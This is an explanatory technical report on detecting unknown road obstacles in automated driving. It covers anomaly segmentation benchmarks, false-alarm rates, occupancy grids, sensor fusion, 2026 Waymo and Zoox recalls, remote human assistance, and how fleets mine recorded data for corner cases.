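Hölle and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was overconfident about features far from its training data. They replaced it with an evidential classifier, whose output can indicate a lack of evidence. Averaged over five benchmarks, FPR95 fell from 4.4% to 2.5%, and AUPRC rose from 87.4% to 90.9%. Both versions used the same image features, so the improvement probably comes from the evidential training. Hölle and colleagues also claim the lowest average FPR95 of any method, but this is less certain because many competing averages cover only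 two to four of the benchmarks. Their classifier runs alongside the segmentation network and leaves its accuracy on known classes unchanged. *A likelihood ratio-based approach to segmenting unknown objects* also uses an added module to preserve this accuracy.

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) applies the likelihood ratio to whole segments instead of single pixels, because separate decisions about neighbouring pixels tend to break an obstacle into fragments. The segments come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines an object when given a prompt. If no prompt lands on an obstacle, SAM produces no segment for it, so the obstacle gets no score.

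### PixOOD: no outliers at all

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) uses no stand-in objects, to avoid the biases that come with choosing them. It takes image features from DINOv2, the pretrained encoder that also helped the simple scores, and models the variation within each known class, since "car", for example, has to cover windscreens, doors and tyres. It condenses the training features of each class into a limited set of representatives, then learns a decision rule for whether a new pixel fits the class well enough to count as familiar.

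This spares developers from guessing what might turn up on the road, but the results vary a lot between test sets. According to figures that Hölle and colleagues collected, PixOOD had an FPR95 of 4.3% on RoadAnomaly, a set of web photos of unusual road scenes, but 54.3% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which also uses web images of animals and odd vehicles.

### Pixels and whole objects

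The table compares three of these methods with plain softmax, using figures from the survey by Shoeb and colleagues. F1 counts whole objects and false regions, so it comes closer to measuring what a car needs than the pixel measures do.

| Method | Outliers in training | Obstacle track: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AUPRC | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 22.6% | 59.3% |
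| Segment likelihood ratio | Yes | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% | 72.6% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 0.30% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| Maximum softmax | No | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 10.3% |

All three score far higher than softmax and the ensemble, whose AUPRC on the obstacle track was 1.06%. RbA has a higher AUPRC on that track than the segment method, but its F1 is 21 points lower. Large obstacles dominate the pixel measures, which may explain part of the gap. PixOOD's low F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown seems to come from covering obstacles only partly. Most of each region it flags lies on a real obstacle, but the average overlap with the obstacles is only 30%.

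RbA's FPR95 is nearly 300 times as high on LostAndFound-NoKnown as on the obstacle track, even though the LostAndFound images look more like its training data. Hölle and colleagues note that mask-based methods can miss small objects, which may partly explain the gap.

The segment method has the best F1 in the table but an FPR95 of 100%, probably because SAM gave no segment to more than 5% of the obstacle pixels. Those pixels would then share the lowest score with the empty road, so the only threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels flags everything. At a stricter threshold, the method's detections are accurate. But no threshold can separate an obstacle that has no segment from empty road, so a car would receive no warning about it.

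### Boxes for unknown objects, and lidar

The strongest recent results for detectors that draw boxes come from a 2026 paper by Ilyas and colleagues, which also supplied the baseline figures for detectors trained only on known classes. They asked ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint these objects into street photos, either on empty road or in place of a known object such as a car. They trained the detector on these images with one extra class for unknown objects, so it learned to draw boxes around them.

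The generator sometimes painted another car when prompted to replace a car with something else, such as a penguin. Ilyas and colleagues used a second network, Grounding DINO, to check each edit and found 1,307 such cars. Restoring the original images and labels raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Average precision is high when a detector finds most objects, draws tight boxes and makes few false detections.

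| Test set | Unknown objects | Found without outliers | Found with outliers | False boxes without | False boxes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 474 | 144 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 419 | 6,772 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 1,245 | 3,932 | 2,565 |

The share found on RoadObstacle rose from 25.5% to 85.2%. Twenty of the 90 painted objects also appear in the test sets, which could have made the test too easy. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained, which lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points. A second detector lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound after the same removal, but it lost 4.1 when they removed 20 objects that don't appear in the test sets, so variety among the outliers seems to matter more than overlap with the test sets.

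The training made the detector worse at known classes, especially rare ones. Average precision fell by 1.2 points for cars, but by 3.5 for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, which started at only 16.6%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to classes that are both uncommon and often painted over. Using a quarter of the outliers kept most of the benefit and lowered average precision by only 0.4 points overall.

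All these test sets consist of camera images, and the evidence for lidar is thinner. The best method in Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner's lidar test was trained without outliers, so its FPR95 of 40% doesn't show how well outlier exposure would work on lidar. Shoeb and colleagues consider the current benchmarks saturated and their scenes too simple, mainly because of the safety rules for recording them. They call for new datasets that combine cameras, lidar and radar and include moving or partly hidden obstacles.

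### Most alarms would be false

On RoadObstacle, a dataset of images chosen because they contain obstacles, the retrained detector drew about as many false boxes as correct ones. The proportion of false boxes would probably be higher on an ordinary drive, where nearly every frame contains no obstacles.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector reports one false object per 10,000 frames and that a real unknown object appears in the car's path once in 1,000 hours. At 10 frames a second, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, or 3,600 in 1,000 hours. Even if it never misses a real object, only about one alarm in 3,600 is real. If unknown objects appeared once in 10 hours instead, there would still be 36 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at one real object per 1,000 hours, the detector could make only one false report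 in 36 million frames.

The benchmarks are much too small to verify a rate like that. The two in the table of pixel methods total 1,370 images, or a little over two minutes of driving at 10 frames a second. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate would be nearly 80 an hour. FPR95 doesn't convert into an alarm rate either, because 1,000 wrongly flagged pixels could be one large phantom object or 1,000 specks that the software filters out.

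An obvious remedy is to act only on alarms that persist. The table is for a detector that flags a real object in 90% of frames, independently in each frame, and has the same illustrative false-alarm rate as before. In the last column, one false alarm in ten comes from something fixed in the scene, such as a shiny patch of tar, which the detector flags in every frame.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance that a real object meets the rule | False alarms an hour, all independent | False alarms an hour, one in ten persistent |
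|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Two frames in a row | 81% | 0.00036 | 0.36 |
| Three of five frames | 99% | 0.0000004 | 0.36 |
| Five frames in a row | 59% | Almost none | 0.36 |

If false alarms were independent, requiring two frames in a row would cut them to about one in 2,800 hours. With persistent false alarms included, no rule in the table gets below 0.36 an hour, or 360 false alarms for each real object. The last column is probably closer to the truth, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and the network tends to repeat its mistakes. Checking several frames therefore has the same weakness as using an ensemble whose members share an error.

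Waiting for five frames in a row also takes 0.4 seconds from first to last, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels 12 metres. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was much longer. Requiring three of five frames is a better compromise, because a missed frame doesn't restart the count and confirmation can come after 0.2 seconds.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the car responds to them. Braking hard 3.6 times an hour would be dangerous in traffic, but slowing slightly or checking the spot with lidar might be acceptable.

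### Unusual trailers and loose tyres

Even a perfect unknown-object detector would ignore an unfamiliar member of a known class. Shoeb and colleagues call an atypical vehicle an anomaly within a known class and reserve "out-of-distribution" for objects from new classes. If RbA's truck query accepts a strangely shaped trailer, the outlier score stays low, which is correct by the method's definition. But the car may still misjudge where the trailer ends or how it will swing round a corner.

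Parts of known objects cause a similar gap. Hölle and colleagues report that their method flags tyres and trailer parts incompletely, because Cityscapes shows both on ordinary vehicles. They regard this as less important than catching truly unknown objects. That seems too relaxed for driving, where a loose tyre on a motorway is a serious hazard.

The detectors also can't flag meaningful combinations of ordinary objects. When a road worker holds a stop sign, every pixel belongs to a person, a pole or a sign, so no pixel is rejected by every class. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an odd location would help only if the model were sensitive to it. Hölle and colleagues classify each feature vector separately so that the surrounding road doesn't obscure a small obstacle. This helps with boxes on the road, but leaves the detector little ability to judge how objects relate to each other.

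Correctly flagging an object as unknown isn't enough to decide how the car should respond, because the label doesn't distinguish between kinds of unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, and that a pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit is more urgent than a roadside billboard.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which train on images and text, might fill some of these gaps because they can draw on descriptions of far more objects and situations than a driving dataset contains. A developer could ask one what is odd about a scene, and it might answer that a man in a high-visibility vest is holding the stop sign.

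There is good evidence that language helps to find unfamiliar objects. Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever a text prompt describes. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, it reached an average precision of 48.3% on RoadObstacle with no training on street obstacles, compared with 11.3% for a detector trained only on known street classes. Training Grounding DINO on painted outliers raised its score to 54.3%. But a prompt has to name something, and nobody knows in advance what the unknown object will be. The choice of generic name also affects the results. When Ilyas and colleagues changed the name of the extra class from "OOD" (out-of-distribution) to "anomaly", average precision rose by 5.5 points on RoadAnomaly and fell by 1.7 on LostAndFound.

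Models that answer in sentences have another weakness. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow question makes a model leave out dangers it would otherwise report. The title refers to human inattentional blindness, as in the experiment where people counting basketball passes often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Shin wrote 36 short driving scenarios, each with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road, and gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

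| Instruction | Share of scenarios in which the model reported the hazard |
|---|---|
| Report all hazards | About 100% |
| Report the lead vehicle's status | 58 to 97%, depending on the model |
| Report only the lead vehicle and nothing else | 8 to 33% |

The bottom row partly tests obedience, since the instruction forbids mentioning anything else. The middle row matters more for driving, because a developer might plausibly build a request for the lead vehicle's status into a car. The experiment shows that models can fail to report a hazard, but the scenarios described each hazard in text, so it doesn't measure how well the models would spot one through a windscreen. Two of the four tested models also did the scoring, with spot checks by Shin, the paper's only author.

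Shin's tests used chest images with a star or a faint disc added. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs, but reported it in 96% of cases when asked to describe everything. Anthropic's models mentioned it about half the time while counting. In radiology texts, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in at least 83% of cases despite a narrow instruction, whereas GPT-5, a reasoning model, left it out every time. Neither size nor reasoning reliably prevented the omissions.

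A car could run a second model that only looks for hazards, which may help catch those its driving model misses. Shin tested a similar approach in 24 radiology scenarios, having a second model look for anything dangerous that the first had left out, and it found every omission.

But open-ended questions bring back false alarms. When asked to describe everything in chest images with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time, although radiology results are only a rough guide to street scenes. Shin's second model raised a false alert in three of 24 harmless scenarios. At that rate, a model asked one question a second would produce 450 false alerts an hour.

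## Generic obstacle checks and human help

An automated car can avoid an object without identifying it. Alongside its list of labelled objects, the software can keep a map of which parts of the nearby road are empty and plan paths only through those parts. The car can then stop for a sofa on the motorway even if the software has no label for it. However, the car may also stop for harmless things, and it can still drive into hazards that are not solid.

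### Mapping the empty road

This map is usually an occupancy grid. It divides the ground around the car into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores for each cell the probability p that something solid is there. When a lidar beam hits something, p rises for the cell where it hit and falls for the cells it crossed on the way.

Software usually stores the log-odds that each cell is occupied, ln(p / (1 − p)), so it can add up the evidence from successive scans. For example, a hit might add 0.85 and a beam passing through the cell might subtract 0.41.

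| Readings for one cell | Log-odds | Probability that it is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One hit | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Three hits | 2.55 | 0.93 |
| Three hits, one pass-through | 2.14 | 0.89 |
| Five pass-throughs | −2.05 | 0.11 |

The top row makes the grid useful when a detector misses an object. A cell behind a parked van, where no beam has reached, stays at 0.5, so the planner can treat it as unknown. A detector's list of objects doesn't show which areas are unknown and which are empty. If the detector misses the sofa, the grid still has a patch of cells that the lidar has never found to be empty.

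Adding up evidence in this way assumes that the scans are independent. A shiny surface that sends back the same false return ten times a second will push the estimate for its cell towards certainty within half a second. A persistent false detection passes a rule that waits for several frames in much the same way.

Before it fills the grid, the software separates the road surface from the things standing on it, usually by height. If it counts only things more than 15 centimetres above the estimated road as obstacles, it misses a plank 10 centimetres thick. Lowering the limit to 8 centimetres would catch the plank, but would also flag speed humps and places where the road rises faster than estimated. Low obstacles are also harder to detect at a distance. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a tyre lying flat can fit between them.

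Cameras don't measure distance directly. Software can calculate it by comparing images from two cameras, or successive frames from one moving camera, but many systems instead train a network to mark the drivable surface or predict which cells are occupied. These networks can fail on unfamiliar objects, for example by mistaking a grey mattress on grey asphalt for road, but predicting whether a cell is occupied is easier than choosing among 19 classes, because every solid object in the training data is a relevant example. Radar's coarse angular resolution can make a metal sign above the road look like a stopped car, so many driver-assistance systems give little weight to returns from stationary objects.

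### Comparing the sensors

Tesla's automatic brakes in the Delray Beach crash required the camera and the radar to agree, which reduced false alarms but caused the system to miss more obstacles. Three sensors allow more options. The table uses the same invented figures as the earlier example: each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles, reports something in 1% of empty scenes, and makes errors independently of the others.

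| The car reacts if | Real obstacles detected | False reports in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports something | 99.99% | 2.97% |
| At least two agree | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

If sensor errors were independent, requiring two of three sensors to agree would produce fewer missed obstacles and fewer false alarms than relying on any single sensor. Real sensors do less well because their errors have shared causes. Heavy spray degrades both cameras and lidar, and a black tyre on dark asphalt gives the camera little contrast and reflects little laser light.

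A car can also treat disagreement between its sensors as a warning. If the camera network labels a stretch of lane "road" with a score of 0.99 and the lidar detects something half a metre high there, the car can slow down before working out which is wrong. This is one of the few checks that can catch a confident error, because it ignores the confidence score. It fails when every sensor misses the object, or when the software weights one sensor so heavily that the others can't change the result.

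### Braking for a plastic bag

To a lidar, a drifting plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust and a low branch can all look solid. How readily the car should brake for them depends on the cost of each mistake. If H is the harm of hitting a real obstacle and B is the harm of braking hard for nothing, braking is the better choice when

p > B / (B + H)

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless hard stop, a hard stop is worthwhile when the chance of a collision without it is above 1%. For a gentle slowdown that does a tenth of the harm, the threshold is about 0.1%. With a lorry close behind, hard braking might be eleven times as harmful as on an empty road, which raises its threshold to 10%. A single threshold therefore makes little sense, so a car can slow a little on weak evidence and brake hard on stronger evidence, needing less evidence to brake hard when nobody is close behind.

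The rule depends on the accuracy of p, which is hard to check for rare objects. Developers can also reduce needless braking by filtering out data such as the thin, scattered lidar returns typical of steam, but every such filter relies on a guess about what is harmless.

### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

Three federal recall filings from 2026 concern hazards that an obstacle check handles badly even when it works as designed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May, covers 3,791 cars. On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Still water is flat and tends to reflect laser beams away from the car, so a lidar receives either no return or one near road level, and neither shows how deep the water is.

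Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather-related controls and map changes. When it filed the recall, it was still developing a permanent fix.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driverless freeway travel and describes 13 entries into freeway work zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

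A closed lane is often the emptiest part of the road, so an occupancy grid would show it as drivable. The cones are solid, but on a freeway they stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them. The car has to recognize that the row of cones means the lane is closed. Twelve of the 13 entries into closed lanes happened on two days, so they were clustered in time, like the two collisions with the same towed pickup.

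Smoke causes the opposite problem, because it can look solid to a lidar although a car can drive through it, and the danger is in what it hides. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software might "not detect and respond to heavy smoke". On 20 June an empty Zoox reached a fire scene that was obscured by smoke and not marked off with cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox found no other event of this kind and released an update on 15 July. It did not explain why the software failed to react to the smoke sooner. A filter that stops a car from braking for steam could have this effect, but the filing does not confirm this.

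The problem extends beyond one company. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers of driverless cars that the agency had documented several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Waymo still had trouble with freeway closures after its June fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the November recall documents. The closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times reports that the recall was filed on 19 November and that Waymo described the fault as entering a closed freeway lane, and continuing to drive in it, in unusual circumstances.

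In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic on a highway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Soon afterwards, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country, which is the only remedy for now.

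The listed entries, 13 in 38 days of spring and 11 in 40 days of autumn, are only weak evidence that the June update achieved little. The fleet had grown by 16%, Waymo had limited freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody has published the number of freeway miles in either period. The autumn incidents do show that the fault persisted in some form after the update.

### Missed, or recognised and misjudged

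The filings describe cases where the software did not recognise the hazard and others where it did but the car carried on anyway. These two kinds of failure need different fixes. The table also includes an earlier Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which cars stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

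| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Not compared here | Set off again too early beside a school bus | The bus, yes |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water and drove on | Yes, and misjudged |
| Waymo, June 2026 (Phoenix, six entries) | 3,871 | Passed signs for a closed ramp | No |
| Waymo, June 2026 (Bay Area, seven entries) | 3,871 | Drove between cones into a closed lane | Unclear |
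| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | Entered a smoke-covered fire scene | Apparently not in time |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Not stated in the press accounts |

Waymo blames the Bay Area entries on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone. It is unclear from that wording how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone.

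Better detection would have helped in Phoenix but would have done little about the flood, because the software had already detected the water. It lacked a rule to stop for water of unknown depth.

According to NHTSA, Waymo's June update improved the recognition of work zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify work zones planned in advance and to give more remote assistance to cars that had already entered one. Advance notice can't cover a closure that police improvise, such as the slow-moving roadblock in November.

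### Slow down, stop or ask

When a driverless car detects that something is wrong, its software can respond in roughly three ways. It can slow down, which gives the sensors more time and a closer view. It can stop, preferably out of the way but otherwise in its lane. Or it can contact a remote assistant, a staff member who looks at the car's sensor data and answers a question or suggests a route.

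Asking a human for help takes the longest. Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds or more to understand a complicated scene. In 20 seconds, a car travels 580 metres at 65 mph and 220 metres at 25 mph. The car must therefore handle anything urgent by itself, and it usually has to slow or stop before a human can help. Stopping is often a reasonable way to gain time on a city street, but a stationary car on a freeway is itself a hazard, which may partly explain why closed freeway lanes have been so troublesome.

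A low confidence score can trigger a request for human help, but so can events that don't depend on the network's confidence in its labels. The planner may find no path through cells known to be empty, two sensors may disagree, an object may keep departing from its predicted path, or the car may have been stationary for too long.

In the Zoox case, human help came after the car had driven into the scene and stopped. The car reversed with guidance from one of Zoox's remote staff, and firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

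### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman regards current robotaxi services as hybrids in which a computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense in corner cases. He argues that robotaxis could not operate without remote staff except in very restricted conditions, and he rejects the industry's description of these staff as optional advisers. He says the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions.

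Remote help depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in corner cases. A car that is confident and wrong sends no request, even if a helper is available. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the signs would not have triggered a request. Detecting a possible hazard may not lead to a request either. In the flood case, the software had detected water that might be impassable, but the filing mentions no request for help before the car drove on.

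The helper also has to understand the scene, and a live view may not be enough. Koopman's examples are a pedestrian on the ground, who may have tripped or been struck by the car, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. In both, the helper needs a recording from before the request. The second resembles what happened in Phoenix, where a helper shown only the view from inside the work zone would not have seen the sign on the ramp.

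A remote helper also needs enough time and authority to act. A company may forbid its staff to move a car remotely because of other safety concerns, which can leave a helper who understands the problem unable to fix it. Waymo's June remedy added capability for remote assistance inside freeway work zones, which suggests that its helpers could previously do less there.

Finally, the system has to limit the harm from the helper's own mistakes. If the car can't tell whether a light is red and the helper wrongly says it is green, the car has no better information on which to overrule the helper. Koopman proposes training, qualifying and monitoring staff. A sensor check would also help in some cases, because a car told to go can still stop for cross traffic that its lidar detects, but not if that traffic appears too late for the car to stop.

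Koopman claims that "in a very real sense" every driverless-car incident in the news is a failure of one of these four. The claim is a stretch for sudden events and fits slower ones much better, such as floods, closures and emergency scenes, where the car has time to stop. When the bus slowed in front of the Cruise taxi, the taxi had a second or two to brake, which was too little time to request help and get an answer. It needed a better prediction of what the bus would do.

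### When every car asks at once

Koopman warns that companies need enough staff to handle a surge in requests for help, for example when a power cut leaves many cars facing dark traffic lights at once. He gives no figures, but a simple model shows how badly such a surge can go.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each asks for help about once every two hours, and each request takes a helper one minute. About eight helpers are busy at a time, so a staff of 12 has some slack. If a power outage makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the fleet would need about 90 helpers, but the 12 on duty can answer only 12 requests a minute. The queue grows until the average car waits about 72 minutes for every ten it drives. About 870 cars are then stopped in the queue, many of them at intersections where the traffic lights are out.

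The model is crude, since a company would call in staff or order cars off the road. But the collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It happens whenever conditions change across a whole city at once, because many cars then ask for help for the same reason, while staffing based on an average day assumes their requests are independent. Letting cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop without asking would remove most of the queue, but it would also remove the human check at the intersections where the software is least certain.

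Companies also encounter more corner cases as they deploy more cars in more cities, and Koopman asks whether they can keep the number of human helpers low enough to make a profit. This gives developers a reason to make cars request help less often, which is safe only if the eliminated requests were unnecessary.

### Passing doubtful detections to a slower model

Researchers have tried replacing the human helper with a large vision-language model running on a remote server. The car drives with its own fast networks and calls the slow model for advice. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIGMA for deciding when to call it.

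The first step screens the objects found by the onboard detector. Objects with confidence scores below a threshold count as uncertain and possibly unknown, and those above it count as reliable. On a set of labelled test images, the chosen threshold maximizes the share of unknown objects that score below it plus the share of known objects that score above it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of unknown objects score below a threshold of 0.5 and 90% of known objects score above it, for a sum of 1.60. At a threshold of 0.7, 85% of unknown objects score below and only 70% of known objects score above, for a sum of 1.55. The method picks 0.5 because its sum is higher, and the 30% of unknown objects that score above 0.5 pass as reliable, which makes them confident errors. The sum does not include objects that the detector missed completely.

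The detector also estimates the uncertainty in each object's position and size, and lowers the confidence score when that uncertainty is high, which may catch some confident errors. An oddly shaped trailer might get a lower score because its edges are hard to locate. The planner also adds a safety margin around each object. If the position error has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres in each horizontal direction, a margin that covers 95% of cases is about 67 centimetres.

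The second step estimates whether an answer would be worth having. SIGMA simulates many slightly different positions for the detected objects, plans a path for each, and compares the cost of that path with the cost of the cautious path the car would otherwise take:

gain = (cost of cautious path − cost of path with the doubt resolved) / cost of cautious path

The car scores each path by how far it deviates from the intended route and how much steering and braking it needs, and lower is better. If the cautious path scores 10 and the paths the car would take without the doubt average 8, the gain is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. The car calls the slow model only if this gain outweighs the price of the call and the expected delay, and if an answer could arrive before the car has to decide.

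This is a sensible way to avoid asking about a strange object in a distant field. But the formula gives a positive gain when the road turns out to be clearer than the car assumed. If the road were worse than assumed, for example because a second obstacle stood behind the first, the better-informed path would score worse and the gain would be negative. The simulation also shifts only objects that the detector has already found, so it never includes missed ones.

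Chen and colleagues acknowledge that seemingly confident predictions near critical areas can still lead to unsafe decisions, but their screening step treats confident detections as reliable. This may do no harm when a box has the wrong label, because the planner steers around the box whatever its label. When the detector misses an object, the planner has no box to steer around and the system has nothing to send to the slow model. Chen and colleagues also assume that the slow model, if it answers in time, is more accurate than the car.

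In tests in the CARLA driving simulator, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary calls to the slow model as a system that called it at fixed intervals. It also raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6% and shortened trips with moving obstacles by up to 26.2%. However, the fixed schedule has an advantage for confident errors, because it sends scenes to the slow model even when the detector's confidence is high.

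## Finding corner cases in fleet data

A car that makes a confident error may still record it. Developers can search the recordings for such errors, add similar scenes to the training data, and check whether the next version of the software handles them. But if a million cars each drive one hour a day and record ten frames a second, they produce 36 billion frames a day for each camera on the car. That is too much to upload or watch, so software in each car has to choose what to save.

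### From a trigger to a test

A trigger is the rule or small model that makes this choice. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, is one of the most detailed public accounts of triggers. Tesla filed it in 2019, when Andrej Karpathy led the company's AI work, and the European Patent Office granted it in May 2025. The patent doesn't prove that Tesla's cars work this way, but Karpathy's public talks describe a similar process.

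Suppose engineers want images of loose tyres. They start with perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples and run them through the driving network that the cars already use. One of its inner layers turns each image into a list of features f₁ to fₙ, and the engineers train a small classifier on those features. In its simplest form, the classifier is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that images with tyres score high. A few hundred examples can be enough because the driving network has already done most of the image processing.

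Tesla can send the classifier to its cars over the air without changing the driving software. According to the patent, a trigger for cobblestone roads could start collecting images within minutes. A car might store up to 100 triggers and run 20 to 40 at a time. A trigger fires when the classifier's score passes a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, and other conditions hold. For example, the car may save at most one clip every 30 minutes, or only clips recorded just after automated driving was switched off. The car then uploads the clip with details such as its speed, steering and location.

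People review the uploads, discard the false ones and label the rest. False alarms matter much less here than in a braking system. If a tyre trigger wrongly fires on one frame in a million, a million car-hours yield 36,000 useless clips. Reviewers spending five seconds on each could reject them all in 50 hours. If a real tyre turns up once in 10,000 hours, the same driving yields about 100 clips of real tyres.

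The trigger shares a weakness with uncertainty estimates taken from the last layer. If the driving network gives a fallen shed the same features as a truck, a classifier that uses those features can't tell them apart either. The patent lets engineers choose an earlier layer, which may preserve more of the difference.

Tesla has also used its fleet this way for ordinary objects. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) describes cars sending back images of stop signs and likely stop signs, some hidden by trees or other objects. The sample contained about 10,000 images.

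Once engineers have a few good clips, they search the stored footage for similar ones and add the labelled clips to the training data. They keep some clips for regression tests, which check that each new version still handles old problems. The newsletter Dynamically Typed lists this as a step in Tesla's process, in which engineers turn wrong predictions into tests before retraining. Clips of the same tyre should go into either the training data or the tests, not both, because a network can pass a test by recognising a stretch of road it was trained on.

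### Running a new network silently

Tesla also runs new networks in customers' cars before letting them control the car, which it calls "shadow mode". According to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, the new network makes predictions while the driver or the active software controls the car. Tesla compares these predictions with what happened.

Karpathy described Tesla's process in June 2021, as reported in TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Tesla compared the silent network with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Over four months, his team developed more than 200 triggers. Some detected errors directly, such as a mismatch between the camera and the radar. Others covered situations the team expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits or cars with objects on the roof. Tesla went through seven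 rounds of collecting data, correcting labels and retraining.

The resulting dataset had one million ten-second videos, or about 2,800 hours. A million cars would film that much in ten seconds, so the dataset was a tiny selection of what the fleet could record.

Asked whether software could generate the triggers, Karpathy said that general triggers would not match the real types of error. A person had to realise that tunnel exits are difficult before anyone could build a trigger for them.

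Tesla has since said less about triggers. In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the company's head of AI, says that Tesla still mines its fleet for corner cases and keeps adding them to a database it uses to evaluate its software. He skips the details of how Tesla finds them. In one example, a driver took over at night because the car came too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. Tesla replayed the clip on newer software, which left more distance when passing the pedestrian. The example shows that the process worked once, on a clip Tesla chose to present.

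### Why a low score is a poor trigger

A low confidence score is the obvious trigger for saving fleet data because it needs no extra classifier, but it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 fallen sheds. The network labels 900 of them "truck" with scores above 0.9, gives 40 of them scores between 0.3 and 0.6, and misses the other 60. A trigger that saves images with scores between 0.3 and 0.6 collects 40 sheds. Extending the range up to 1 would also collect the 900 confident errors, along with every real truck detected with a score in that range. No range would collect the 60 missed sheds, because they have no score.

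The saved clips would also mislead the engineers. All 40 show the network uncertain about a shed, so the engineers might conclude that it usually gives a warning, but it does so only 4% of the time.

### Takeovers, sensors and changing labels

A trigger can find confident errors if it uses evidence other than the network's confidence score. Driver takeovers are one source, because the driver reacts to the road. If a driver brakes for the shed, the takeover marks the moment even if the network gave "truck" a score of 0.99. When a network runs silently, without controlling the car, hard braking by the driver is similar evidence if the network detected nothing ahead.

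However, drivers also take over because they want a different lane or are impatient. If only five in 1,000 takeovers follow a perception error, reviewers have to watch an average of 200 clips to find each one. Inattentive drivers don't take over when the system makes an error, as in Tesla's two Florida crashes. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the closest equivalents to takeovers are requests for remote help and sudden stops.

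Disagreement between sensors can flag rare cases without any action by the driver. In the Delray Beach crash, the camera's detections never matched the radar's, so a trigger for such mismatches would probably have fired. But this check requires both sensors, and by June 2021 Tesla had started shipping cars without radar. Karpathy said the radar was adding noise. Those cars can still compare detections from cameras with overlapping views, but glare or fog can affect several cameras at once.

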